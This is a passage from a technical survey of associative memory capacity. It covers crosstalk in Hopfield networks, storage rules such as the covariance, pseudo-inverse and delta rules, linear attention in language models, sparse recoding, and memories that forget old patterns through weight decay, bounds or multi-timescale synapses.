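The three-pattern check also shows that the details that distinguish similar patterns are at risk. Crosstalk from similar patterns supports the units on which they agree and can override the units on which they differ.

### Handwritten digits compared with synthetic patterns

Real data usually combine both kinds of correlation. In *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, Bielmeier and Friedland (2025) tried to measure the effect of correlated pixels separately from that of similarity between pictures. They used a dense associative memory with interaction orders from 6 to 38 and 784 units, one for each pixel in an MNIST handwritten-digit image.

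The study compared sets of digits with sets of synthetic patterns that had the same average Hamming distance, which is the number of units on which two patterns differ. The units in the synthetic patterns were independent, and a shared bias towards one value controlled how far apart the patterns were. The digit images were selected to give the required average distance. Capacity was the largest number of patterns that the network could recall with no wrong bits after one update.

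The average distance between patterns had by far the larger effect. Capacity grew exponentially with it for both digits and synthetic patterns. At the same average distance, the network stored somewhat fewer digits, and the gap widened as the order increased.

MNIST digits are similar to begin with, largely because they share a blank background. In a large sample from the training set, two images differ on average in about 112 of 784 pixels, an overlap of 0.71. Higher orders make such overlaps manageable. At order 20, for example, a pattern with an overlap of 0.71 has an influence of about 0.71^19, or roughly 0.002.

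Bielmeier and Friedland suggest that these memories may handle interactions between features less well than separate patterns, but leave a full explanation to later work. A simpler possibility is that the two kinds of data had the same average distance between patterns but different spreads. Synthetic patterns with independent units are all about equally far apart, while two images of the same digit can be much closer than average. At order 20, a pattern with an overlap of 0.9 has about 80 times the influence of one at 0.71, so a few very close pairs could account for the gap. Testing this would require matching the whole distribution of distances. Each set also contained only 50 patterns, so the experiment could not measure capacities above 50.

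### When similar patterns merge into one memory

Similarity is useful when the stored patterns are imperfect copies of an original worth recovering. Suppose there are A random patterns, called archetypes, and the network receives only E noisy examples of each. Each unit in an example matches its archetype with probability (1 + r)/2, where r is the quality of the examples. The examples are perfect copies at r = 1 and pure noise at r = 0. At r = 0.5, an example differs from its archetype on a quarter of its units, on average.

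The network stores all M = A·E examples with the outer-product rule. The noise differs from one example to the next and tends to cancel, while the contributions from the archetype add up. If the network is in the archetype's state, that archetype's examples together support each unit with an average strength of E·r². When this signal is scaled to 1, the noise in those examples adds a variance of

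(1 − r²)/(E·r²)

and the examples of all the other archetypes add

(A/N)·[1 + (1 − r⁴)/(E·r⁴)]

With many examples, the noise term disappears and the crosstalk term approaches A/N. The network then behaves as if it had stored the A clean archetypes directly.

For example, suppose a network of 1,000 units stores 50 examples of each of 40 archetypes, with r = 0.5. That is 2,000 patterns, 14 times the limit for unrelated ones. The two variances add up to only 0.11, so the first update from an archetype's state gets about 0.1% of the units wrong. Adding examples of the same archetypes would reduce the error further.

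A more exact limit has to allow for errors that cause further errors. Stojnic calculated it by finding the largest number of archetypes for which the energy still has a local minimum close to the archetype. The boundary depends on two numbers that describe how one archetype's examples correlate, σ₁ = 1 − r² and σ₂ = 1 + (E − 1)r². Stojnic evaluates it numerically, but the conditions reduce to finding the largest value of

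A/N = (2/π)·e^(−2x²) / [(E − 1)σ₁²/(λ − σ₁)² + σ₂²/(λ − σ₂)²]

over all x for which λ exceeds σ₂, where

λ = √π·E·r²·erf(x)·e^(x²)/(2x)

As in the equation for the Hopfield limit, erf(x) is the final overlap, but here the overlap is with the archetype. At E = 1 and r = 1, the formula reduces to the Hopfield equation, with its maximum of 0.138.

Agliari, Duarte Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral criteria for generalization in unsupervised Hebbian nets*, had already found a simpler approximation from the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions. When the examples are informative enough, the eigenvalues split into two groups, and the A largest correspond to the archetypes. When they are too noisy, the groups merge and the archetypes no longer stand out. The split disappears at

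A/N = E²r⁴ / [(E − 1)^(1/3)·(1 − r²)^(2/3) + (1 + (E − 1)r²)^(2/3)]³

Solving both equations for a network of 1,000 units and 2,000 stored examples gives the lowest quality at which the network can recover the archetypes:

| Archetypes | Examples of each | Minimum r, Stojnic | Minimum r, Agliari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

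A network with few archetypes and many examples of each can therefore work from very poor data. At r = 0.28, an example matches its archetype on only 64% of its units, compared with 50% by chance.

The eigenvalue condition is necessary for recovery but does not guarantee it. For perfect copies, the condition would allow as many archetypes as units, about seven times the true limit. Stojnic's boundary gives the correct limit for perfect copies, which is 138 archetypes, or about 14.5 copies of each if the total is 2,000. In simulations of this size that started from an overlap of 0.95 with an archetype, recovery broke down close to Stojnic's boundary at every quality. Agliari and colleagues found that a modified storage rule could extend recovery almost to the boundary their own formula gives.

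However, the network loses the individual examples. When it starts from one example, the other examples of the same archetype each have an overlap of r² with it, and together they push every unit towards the archetype's value with a strength of about (E − 1)r³. Where the example differs from the archetype, this push opposes the example's own signal, which has a strength of 1. At r = 0.5, the push exceeds that signal once there are ten examples. With 50 examples, its strength is about 6, so the network sets nearly all of the 250 units that differ to the archetype's values and produces almost the same output for all 50 examples.

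Agliari and colleagues ran simulations that started close to a stored example. When the network stored fewer examples than it had units, it sometimes settled on the archetype and sometimes returned the example, depending on r and E. When it stored more examples than units, it could still recover archetypes under the right conditions, but it never retrieved an individual example. They treat retrieving an example as overfitting because their model's task is to find the archetype. If the task is to remember a particular example, merging the examples into the archetype is a memory failure.

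The limit of 1/a³ for biased patterns comes from the same calculation. Patterns with mean activity a are noisy examples of a single archetype in which every unit is +1, and their quality is r = a. With a = 0.2 and 125 stored patterns, a network that starts in a stored pattern settles into a state where nearly every unit is +1.

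## Storage rules and codes that reduce overlap

Crosstalk between similar patterns remains even in a larger memory, but a designer can reduce it by changing the rule that turns patterns into weights or by recoding the patterns before storing them. The simplest rules remove only what all the patterns share, while stronger ones cancel the crosstalk between every pair.

### Subtracting mean activity

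When the units of dense patterns have a mean activity of a, M stored patterns together push every unit towards +1 with a strength of about M·a³. The covariance rule removes this push by subtracting the mean before it multiplies the activities at the two ends of a connection:

W_ij = (1/N)·Σ (x_i − a)(x_j − a)

Here x_i is the value of unit i in a pattern, and the sum runs over all the patterns. The crosstalk from each unrelated pattern now averages 0 instead of a³.

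The subtraction also makes the signal uneven. The pattern being recalled contributes (x_i − a)(1 − a²), which is stronger at the −1 units than at the +1 units. Moving every unit's threshold from 0 to −a(1 − a²) corrects this and makes the signal-to-noise ratio the same as for unbiased patterns. In the earlier example, with 125 patterns, 1,000 units and a = 0.2, about half of the −1 units flipped on the first update. With the covariance rule and the new threshold, only 0.2% flip.

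For sparse patterns, the mean activity is the coding level f, so the rule subtracts f. If the patterns are unrelated, the number of patterns the rule can store per connection grows roughly as 1/(f ln(1/f)).

### Correcting for popular units

A single mean is not enough if some units are active in many more patterns than others. In *Uninformative memories will prevail*, Kropff and Treves call the fraction of patterns that use unit j its popularity, a_j. If the rule subtracts f everywhere, each stored pattern still adds an average push of

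(a_i − f)(ā − f)

to unit i, where ā is the average popularity of the units active in the current pattern. (The weights are scaled by the number of active inputs.) Suppose f is 0.1, and both unit i and the active units have a popularity of 0.2. Each stored pattern then adds 0.01, while the sought pattern gives an active unit a signal of 0.81. After about 90 patterns, a silent unit with this popularity receives as much input as an active unit of average popularity. Adding more units or connections does not change that number.

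Kropff and Treves subtract each sending unit's own popularity instead:

W_ij ∝ Σ x_i (x_j − a_j)

The average push is a product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. In simulations, Kropff and Treves counted how many patterns a network could store while still recalling 70% of them. For unrelated patterns, this number grew in proportion to the number of connections per unit under both the covariance rule and the popularity rule. For correlated patterns, it still grew in proportion under the popularity rule, but under the covariance rule it fell towards zero in the most highly connected networks.

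The corrected rule makes some memories more fragile than others. The number of connections a pattern needs is roughly proportional to the average of a_j(1 − a_j) over its active units, where a_j is the popularity of unit j. A pattern whose active units have a popularity of 0.2 needs about 3.4 times as many connections as one whose units have a popularity of 0.05. When Kropff and Treves removed connections at random from a network of 500 units, the patterns with high averages failed first. They treat this average as a measure of information, so the less informative memories survive.

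They suggest this could explain why patients with damaged memory for concepts tend to lose concepts of living things before those of non-living things. In a set of 541 concepts described by 2,526 features, living things had higher averages, although the two groups overlapped. The support is indirect because the network stored these descriptions too poorly to simulate the damage directly. The rule also requires each unit's popularity to be known in advance, so it suits slow learning from repeated exposure better than memory for single events.

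### Cancelling crosstalk with the pseudo-inverse rule

Two patterns can still resemble each other after the memory subtracts what they share with the rest. The pseudo-inverse rule, or projection rule, uses the overlaps of all the stored patterns to cancel the crosstalk between them. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) credits its use in Hopfield networks to Kanter and Sompolinsky.

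Write the keys as the columns of a matrix Q and the values as the columns of V. Multiplying a cue by Qᵀ gives its overlap with every stored key. The outer-product rule uses these overlaps directly as the strengths of the values in the output. For the cue q₁, they form the first column of the overlap matrix G = QᵀQ, so multiplying them by the inverse of G gives 1 for the first value and 0 for all the others. The weight matrix is therefore

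W = V G⁻¹ Qᵀ

and WQ = V G⁻¹ G = V, which means that every key returns its own value exactly. In the two-key example with c = 0.5, the cue q₁ has overlaps of 1 and 0.5. The inverse turns them into 1 and 0, and W is the matrix with rows (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155) that returned both values perfectly.

The inverse exists only if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. There can be at most N such keys. According to *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023), random patterns of +1s and −1s in a large network are almost always linearly independent if there are fewer patterns than units. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store 999 of them exactly, while the Hebbian rule stores about 138 with a few errors.

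However, each weight now depends on every stored pattern. According to *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024), the rule needs all the patterns at once, and the weights must be recomputed from scratch to add another. Keeping a record of the directions that the stored keys occupy avoids this recomputation, but it requires a second matrix when keys and values differ.

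### Gardner's bound and damaged cues

The pseudo-inverse rule makes each unit's input match a target value exactly, but a network of +1s and −1s needs only the correct sign. Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 how many random patterns the best possible weights could store under this looser condition. Her calculation also allows for a margin κ, the least input that a unit must receive in the correct direction, divided by the length of its weight vector. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gives the maximum load as

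α(κ) = 1 / [(1/√(2π)) ∫ (z + κ)² e^(−z²/2) dz]

with the integral running from −κ to infinity. At κ = 0, the limit is two patterns per unit. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) notes that an earlier geometric argument by Cover gives the same number.

The margin determines how much damage to a cue the network can repair. If the cue has an overlap of m with the pattern, a unit with margin κ is wrong after one update with probability Φ(−κm/√(1 − m²)). Under the pseudo-inverse rule without self-connections, random patterns have a margin of about √((1 − α)/α), where α is the load M/N. For cues with 10% of their units wrong, this gives:

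| Margin κ | Load, pseudo-inverse | Gardner's maximum load | Wrong after one update, pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | about half |

The pseudo-inverse rule is nearly optimal up to a load of about 0.5, but at that load an update barely improves a cue with 10% errors. At a load of 0.8, the first update makes such a cue worse. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* notes that the load approaches 2 only as the range of cues that lead to a memory shrinks to nothing.

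The order of updates also affects this range. In simulations from *Enhancing associative memory recall and storage capacity using confocal cavity QED* (2020), dynamics that follow the steepest descent in energy tolerated more than twice as many cue errors as random updates did at high loads.

Gardner's limit of 2 applies to random patterns. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that the limit can be lower if similar inputs need different outputs. The limit is still at least 1 for any choice of outputs if every subset of N or fewer inputs is linearly independent. If similar inputs usually need the same output, as with biased patterns, the limit can exceed 2.

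### Training each unit to maximise redundancy

Getting closer to Gardner's bound usually takes repeated training instead of a single formula. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) first measured what two sources reveal about each unit's output in an ordinary Hopfield network. One source is the input from the other units, and the other is the unit's correct value in the stored pattern, which serves as a target. Below the network's capacity, both gave largely the same information. This shared information, called redundancy, fell once the network was overloaded.

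They then trained each unit's weights by gradient ascent to maximize redundancy. Networks of 100 units stored patterns up to a load of 1.59, compared with about 0.14 for the Hebbian rule. Networks trained to maximize a more familiar quantity, the mutual information between a unit's output and its target, reached 1.62, so the high capacity does not depend on separating out redundancy. The best combination of goals gave a load of 1.70.

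At these loads, the networks could barely repair damaged cues. Above a load of about 0.8, Blümel and colleagues found almost no tolerance for errors with any of the methods they compared. By Gardner's formula, even the best weights have a margin of only 0.15 at a load of 1.59. Starting from a cue with 1% errors, a unit at that margin would be wrong 23% of the time after one update.

Blümel and colleagues also tested patterns in which neighbouring units tend to agree. As this correlation increased, capacity rose under the redundancy rule and fell under the Hebbian rule. The rise agrees with Monasson's earlier result that correlation within patterns can increase capacity when the weights are the best possible. They describe these as first experiments and did not test correlation between patterns. Their rule also requires a lot of computation, because each unit has to estimate the joint probabilities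 of its inputs and output.

### Correcting one pair at a time

The delta rule is the error correction that overwrote part of the older pair in the two-key example. It needs only the current weights and the newest pair. For a key q of length 1 and its value v, the update is

W ← W + (v − Wq)qᵀ

The part in brackets is the error in the current output. After the update, the output for q is exactly v, and the output for an older key q₁ changes by that error multiplied by q·q₁, the overlap between the two keys.

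If the memory presents the two example pairs alternately, each update halves the remaining error when c = 0.5, and the weights approach the pseudo-inverse solution. In a stream where each pair appears only once, the memory cannot make these repeated corrections. With random keys of N components, each new pair removes on average 1/N of an older pair's signal, which falls to e^(−t/N) after t more pairs. For 3,000 random pairs and keys of 1,000 components, the approximate cosines between recalled and true values are:

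| Pairs stored since | Outer-product rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2,999 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The outer-product memory is overloaded and recalls every pair equally badly. The delta rule keeps the newest pairs accurate by overwriting the oldest.

### Linear attention as an associative memory

Some large language models use these storage rules. Most large language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism stores a key and a value for every token read so far and compares each new query with all the keys. Storage therefore grows with the length of the text, and total computation grows with the square of that length. Linear attention replaces the stored list with a fixed-size matrix. It adds the outer product of each token's value and key to the matrix, and reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query. Hartl, Zólyomi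 and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, identify this as the Hebbian memory that Kohonen studied, with the query as the cue.

The fixed size brings back crosstalk, because at most d keys with d components can be mutually orthogonal, however long the text is. According to Zhang and colleagues, Schlag and colleagues showed in 2021 that linear attention is equivalent to an older design, the fast-weight programmer, and identified the loss of capacity as non-orthogonal keys accumulate. Schlag and colleagues used the delta rule so that the memory could revise a stored value instead of adding another to it. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a key-value pair that arrives twice. The outer-product rule adds the pair again, while the delta rule leaves the memory unchanged because there is no error to correct.

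*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) describes the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the current key. Later designs also let old content fade. *KDA+* (2026) explains that Gated DeltaNet shrinks the whole matrix before each correction, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate decay rate for each component of the key.

These changes help control what the matrix keeps but do not remove its size limit. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) points out that once there are too many distinct associations, new ones overwrite old ones along the directions their keys share. It proposes a small separate store for exact copies of the pairs that required the largest corrections.

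Many more pairs can be stored before recall fails on the easier test of picking the right value from a known list. For this test, Barnfield and colleagues put the limit for the best matrix at M ln M = N²/2. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) estimates the limit for the outer-product rule at M ln M = N²/8 and reports that numerical tests agree. For N = 1,000, the formulas give about 46,000 pairs for the best matrix and 13,000 for the outer-product rule.

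The factor of 8 comes from the extremes of the crosstalk, which has a standard deviation of √M/N when the correct score is scaled to 1. Among M pairs, the highest wrong score is typically about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average wrong score, and the lowest correct score is about as far below the average correct score. All the pairs pass the test only if the two averages are at least 2√(2 ln M) standard deviations apart, which requires N² to exceed 8M ln M.

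Hartl and colleagues try to reduce the damage that each correction does. Their Kronecker delta rule corrects only the strength with which a key retrieves its own value, not the rest of the output error. Storing a new pair then changes an older pair's strength in proportion to both the overlap between their keys and the overlap between their values. If the values are orthogonal, the older pair keeps its full strength.

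The newer pair still interferes with the older output, though. In the two-key example, the Kronecker rule produces the same matrix as the outer-product rule, so the output for q₁ is v₁ + 0.5v₂. Hartl and colleagues report that their design was competitive with other linear-attention designs in language models with 1.5 billion parameters, and particularly strong on long texts. Those models also contain gates that forget old content, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the storage rule.

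### Whitening the keys

Recoding the keys before storage can make even the plain outer-product rule work well. Centring subtracts the average key. Whitening also rescales the keys to vary equally in every direction, which prevents a few strong directions from dominating their similarities.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 pictures, whitening reduced the average sum of squared similarities to 0.008, compared with 0.05 after centring alone. Whitening also raised the best possible cosine to 0.996, although it kept only 256 of the original 2,048 dimensions. For STL-10 pictures, centring only slightly lowered the number of features needed per item to reach a cosine of 0.95, from 30.6 to 28.6. Whitening lowered it to 9.7, close to the number needed for unrelated keys.

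Whitening is closely related to the pseudo-inverse rule. If the keys are linearly independent, fully whitening them without subtracting the mean makes them orthogonal, and an outer-product memory then gives the same outputs as the pseudo-inverse rule. Whitening also has the same weakness as that rule, because stretching the weak directions amplifies any damage to the cue along them. Zhang and colleagues used only exact cues, so their tests do not measure this effect.

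Whitening the keys had another drawback in the tests where similar keys tended to have similar values. It worsened recall in small memories, though it improved recall in larger ones. The change came at about 2.7 features per item on average.

With the original keys, crosstalk from similar pictures partly supported the correct value, strengthening the signal relative to the random noise in a small memory. In a larger memory, that noise matters less, and the remaining crosstalk becomes the main source of error. Whitening removes both helpful and harmful crosstalk, so the choice between original and whitened keys depends on the size of the memory and on whether similar inputs need similar outputs.

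### Expanding patterns into a sparse layer

A network can also separate dense patterns by feeding them into a larger layer where only a few units become active, as the fruit fly's smell circuit does. Suppose each unit in the new layer computes a random weighted sum of the inputs, and only the units with the highest sums become active. For two dense patterns, the sums have a correlation equal to the patterns' overlap. If the sums follow a bell curve, the overlap between the two sparse codes is:

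| Overlap of the inputs | 5% of units active | 1% of units active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

A larger layer leaves these average overlaps unchanged, but it has enough active units to distinguish many patterns even when only a small share of its units is active.

The same separation also reduces the overlap between a stored pattern and a damaged copy of it. A dense cue with 5% of its units wrong has an overlap of 0.9 with the original, but if the sparse code has 1% of its units active, the codes for the cue and the original share only 54% of their active units. The memory must then complete a pattern that is missing almost half of its active units and may contain as many wrong ones. A new input that resembles a stored one also retrieves less of the stored value, even when that value would be a good guess for the new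 input.

Kropff and Treves cite evidence that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal system, separates patterns in this way for memories of events. They also describe advantages of keeping related memories similar. For example, correlations between concepts may help one concept bring another to mind, and they appear to drive priming, in which one concept makes a related one easier to retrieve.

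### Learning sparse codes for images

A Willshaw memory needs codes that each have few active units and that, across the stored patterns, use all units about equally often. Raw images rarely meet either condition. In *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*, Sacouto and Wichert (2023) trained an encoder to produce such codes while giving similar images similar codes.

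The encoder divides its units into groups, each of which receives input from a different region of the image. The units in a group learn typical contents for that region, and only the closest match becomes active, so the code has exactly one active unit per group, as in the Gripon–Berrou design. A penalty on units that win too often spreads activity more evenly. Images that match in some regions share part of their code, whereas with a single large group they would share either their only active unit or nothing.

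Sacouto and Wichert tested the codes on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). When an autoassociative memory of 1,024 units stored about eight times as many patterns as it had units, most of the recalled units were still correct, even when parts of the cues were deleted. Codes from a standard sparse-coding method produced many more false units as the memory filled.

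Sacouto and Wichert's formula gives a recommended 8 active units per pattern for a memory of this size. With that number, the earlier Willshaw formula predicts about 0.6 false units per recall for 8,192 random patterns and intact cues. The learned codes performed almost as well as random ones when the memory stored pairs of images, but produced more errors when the memory was very full. Sacouto and Wichert attribute the difference to the learned codes still using some units more often than others.

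*Multi-Modal Associative Memory* (Simas, 2022) uses a related encoder to turn MNIST digits into sparse codes and stores each code with its label in a Willshaw memory. The memory can retrieve either one from the other, so it can classify an image or generate one from a label.

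## Memories that keep storing by erasing old patterns

Better storage rules and sparser codes raise the number of patterns a memory can hold, but a memory that keeps storing patterns will eventually exceed any limit. In the earlier Willshaw memory of 1,000 units, with 10 active per pattern, only about one weight in 8,000 would still be 0 after 100,000 patterns. A Hopfield network past its limit loses both old and new patterns.

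The delta rule avoids this by overwriting old patterns, but it has to compute an error for every new pair. A simpler remedy is to erase a little of every old pattern. Researchers call memories that do this palimpsests, after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and reused.

### Weights that decay

Suppose a dense memory multiplies every weight by 1 − λ, where λ is a small number, before it adds each new pattern with the outer-product rule. A pattern that has had t others stored after it then has a signal of

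(1 − λ)^t ≈ e^(−λt)

The crosstalk comes from all the other patterns, each weakened according to its age. A pattern of age s contributes e^(−2λs)/N to its variance, and these contributions add up to about 1/(2λN). This total doesn't depend on how long the memory has been running or which pattern is being recalled. Old patterns become unrecallable because their own signal fades relative to this constant interference.

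For 1,000 units and λ = 0.01, the crosstalk has a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The Hopfield network fails at 138 patterns, when the signal is about 2.7 standard deviations of the crosstalk. By the same one-step criterion, the signal here must stay above 0.60. The signal of a pattern stored t patterns ago is e^(−0.01t), which falls to 0.60 at t = 50, so the network can recall about the 50 most recent patterns.

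| λ | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Recent patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.41 | none |
| 0.005 | 0.32 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 25 |

If the weights decay too slowly, so many old traces remain that even the newest pattern cannot be recalled. If they decay too fast, there is little crosstalk but patterns fade quickly.

The best λ follows from the same formulas. Let z be the required number of standard deviations, 2.7 here. A pattern passes as long as e^(−2λt) is at least z²/(2λN), so the window of recallable patterns has length

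t = ln(2λN/z²)/(2λ)

A pattern's lifetime t is longest when the decay rate λ satisfies 2λN/z² = e, which gives t = N/(e·z²). A memory that stores all its patterns at equal strength can hold N/z² of them. Even at the best decay rate, continuous storage therefore reduces the capacity by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Mézard, Nadal and Toulouse (1986), in *Solvable models of working memories*, analysed this kind of memory with the replica method, which includes the feedback between errors. They found the same factor of e in the limit of nearly perfect recall. Without that restriction, their results give a best λ of about 8.4/N and no recall if λ is below about 3/N. Dubreuil and colleagues give the resulting capacity as about 0.05N, compared with 0.14N for the ordinary Hopfield network. Simulations by Mézard and colleagues with up to 320 units gave a slightly higher capacity, 0.059N, and they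 attributed the difference mainly to the small size of the networks.

Repeating a pattern protects it because its traces add up. If a pattern returns every L storage steps, its signal just before each return is e^(−λL)/(1 − e^(−λL)). At λ = 0.01, this signal stays above 0.60 as long as L is below about 98. A pattern that returns every 98 steps is therefore never lost, while a pattern stored once is lost after 50 others. Even at λ = 0.003, where the network cannot recall any pattern it has stored only once, it can keep one that returns every 215 steps.

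### Weights with a bound

Decay requires a change to every weight at every step. In 1986, Giorgio Parisi proposed limiting the size of the weights instead. Each new pattern moves every weight up or down by 1/√N, and a weight that would pass +A or −A stops there. *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network* (Lepre, 2026) reports that Parisi's simulations never reached total confusion if A was well chosen, and that the network could still recall the most recent 0.04N patterns.

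A weight that has reached the bound has the same value whichever way an earlier pattern pushed it, so it no longer holds any trace of that pattern. In a large network, the signal left from an old pattern equals the share of weights that have not touched a bound since the network stored that pattern. With random patterns, each weight follows a random walk, and the time it takes to reach a bound grows as A²N.

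A larger A therefore lengthens the memory, but it also raises the variance of the crosstalk, which is A²/3. Lepre calculated that the window is longest at A = 0.35, where it contains 0.0405N patterns, or 40 patterns for 1,000 units. The oldest of them has 54% of its original signal, again about 2.7 standard deviations of the crosstalk. At A = 0.69, only about three patterns would remain, and above 0.755 the network cannot recall even the newest. Lepre also simulated recall from cues with 10% of their units flipped, and the results, extrapolated to very large networks, agreed with these predictions. Random errors in the units' updates shortened the window considerably but hardly changed the best value of A.

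Older patterns within the window are harder to recall from damaged cues. *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness* (Marinari, 2019) found that the range of damaged cues that lead back to a pattern shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age. The network may stay in an old pattern if it starts exactly there, but fail to reach it from a slightly wrong cue.

Removing unwanted stable states can widen the window of recallable patterns. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, started a network from random states, let it settle, and subtracted a small multiple of each resulting state's outer product from the weights. This procedure, called dreaming or unlearning, mostly weakens states that match no stored pattern. With bounded weights and a load of 0.4, it raised the number of recallable patterns from 0.043N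 to 0.139N, extrapolated to large networks. Too much dreaming also erased the stored patterns.

In that test, dreaming began after all the patterns had been stored. Marinari and colleagues also alternated learning and dreaming, but with a fixed set of patterns presented repeatedly, so neither test shows how wide the window would be in an endless stream of new patterns. Alternating worked over a broad range of settings with bounds, but without them it required learning and dreaming to balance almost exactly.

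### Weights with only two values

Parisi's rule needs weights that can take many values. At A = 0.35, a weight can take about 23 values in a network of 1,000 units and about 700 in a network of a million. Continuous storage becomes much harder when each weight can take only two values.

Suppose the weights are +1 or −1, and each new dense pattern sets a random share q of them to the values that store it. The new pattern's signal is then q, and each later pattern reduces it by a factor of 1 − q. A larger q makes the signal stronger at first but also makes it fade faster. Recall requires a signal at least z times the standard deviation of the crosstalk, which is 1/√N for N units. The best q keeps only √N/(e·z) patterns, which is about 4 for 1,000 units and 136 for a million. With finely graded weights that decay, a million units would keep about 50,000.

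Two-valued weights are only part of the cause. Feng and Brunel cite a result that a dense network still holds 0.10N patterns if it rounds its weights only once, after storing all the patterns. When patterns arrive in a stream, the network has to round after each one, so small contributions to a weight cannot add up.

Sparse patterns greatly reduce this problem because each one affects few weights. The Amit–Fusi rule, named after Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi, extends the Willshaw memory in this way. When a new pattern arrives:

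- a weight of 0 between two active units becomes 1 with probability q₊;
- a weight of 1 between an active and an inactive unit becomes 0 with probability q₋;
- a weight between two inactive units stays as it is.

In a pattern with 10 of 1,000 units active, 45 pairs have both units active and 9,900 have just one. The weakening probability must therefore be small, or each pattern would erase far more than it stored. If δ is the ratio of the two effects, 2f(1 − f)q₋ divided by f²q₊, the fill fraction settles at

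p = 1/(1 + δ)

instead of rising to 1. After t more patterns, a weight between two active units of a stored pattern is 1 with probability

p + q₊(1 − p)·e^(−t·f²·q₊/p)

This starts high and falls towards p, the value for any pair of units. Once it gets too close to p, the memory cannot distinguish the pattern's own weights from the background.

Dubreuil and colleagues calculated the best settings for very large networks. Strengthening is certain (q₊ = 1), the fill fraction is 0.28, and the oldest recallable pattern still has 72% of its weights set. In the example with 10 active units, weakening would have a probability of only about 1%. With the best settings, the memory holds 0.083 bits per weight, compared with 0.69 for the Willshaw memory. They attribute the lower capacity to the uneven strength of the patterns. A full Willshaw memory stores every pattern just well enough to be recalled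 from an intact cue. The Amit–Fusi memory stores recent patterns well enough to be recalled from damaged cues, but the bit count doesn't include this tolerance.

Presenting the same patterns many times, with small changes each time, recovers much of the loss:

| Storage | Bits per weight | Erases old patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Willshaw rule | 0.69 | no |
| Amit–Fusi rule, each pattern shown once | 0.083 | yes |
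| Repeated, strengthening and weakening equal | 0.35 | yes |
| Repeated, as noisy copies sharing 80% of active units | 0.12 | yes |
| Repeated, no weakening | 0.69 | no |

The last row is the Willshaw memory again. With some weakening, the network can also learn a pattern from imperfect copies and gradually replace an old set of patterns with a new one.

Finite networks show a similar gap. With 10,000 units, the memory stored about 7,800 patterns shown once and 70,000 shown repeatedly with equal strengthening and weakening. Here Dubreuil and colleagues counted patterns up to the age at which half are still recalled exactly. Adding inhibition proportional to total activity, which compensates for patterns with unusually many active units, raised the number of patterns stored after one showing to 12,000.

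### Erasing a Bloom filter

The Amit–Fusi rule erases each weight independently, which has its own drawback. Sterne's dissertation, *Distributed associative memory*, found the same problem in a version of its Bloom-filter memory that forgets old patterns. Overwriting the bits independently reduced that memory's performance to a level comparable with the Hopfield network.

A calculation with an ordinary Bloom filter suggests why. Suppose each item uses 10 positions, half the bits are 1, and each of an old item's bits has a 90% chance of surviving. If the losses are independent, all 10 survive only 35% of the time, so a test that requires all 10 rejects most old items. Accepting items with at least 8 of their 10 bits set would recognise 93% of the old ones but raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. If the filter instead erased whole items, it could remove 10% of them and still recognise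 the other 90% with the stricter test.

But a set bit, like a Willshaw weight, does not show which items use it. Sterne used ideas from error-correcting codes to avoid overwriting bits independently, which recovered the lost performance. Storing whole numbers instead of bits, so that several patterns can add up at the same position, also worked.

### Synapses with several timescales

A synapse that changes at a single rate can store strong traces or lasting ones, but not both. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed giving each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds. They compared the synapse to a row of increasingly wide beakers joined by increasingly narrow tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the weight used for recall, and storing a pattern adds or removes liquid there.

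The change then spreads slowly along the row. After t more patterns, it has spread through beakers whose combined size grows as √t, so the trace in the first beaker falls as 1/√t. Liquid also flows back from the slow beakers, restoring some of what recent patterns changed. Each added beaker multiplies the longest timescale by a constant, so the number of beakers needed grows only as the logarithm of the memory's lifetime.

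With this slower decline, the number of patterns retained grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, whereas for simple two-valued weights it grows as the square root. If traces fall as 1/√t, the crosstalk variance is the sum of 1/s over all ages s, divided by N. This sum grows logarithmically with the range of ages, so retention grows slightly more slowly than the number of synapses. For a million units and a row of beakers that covers a million patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.0038. By the one-step criterion, the network could recall about the last 9,500 patterns.

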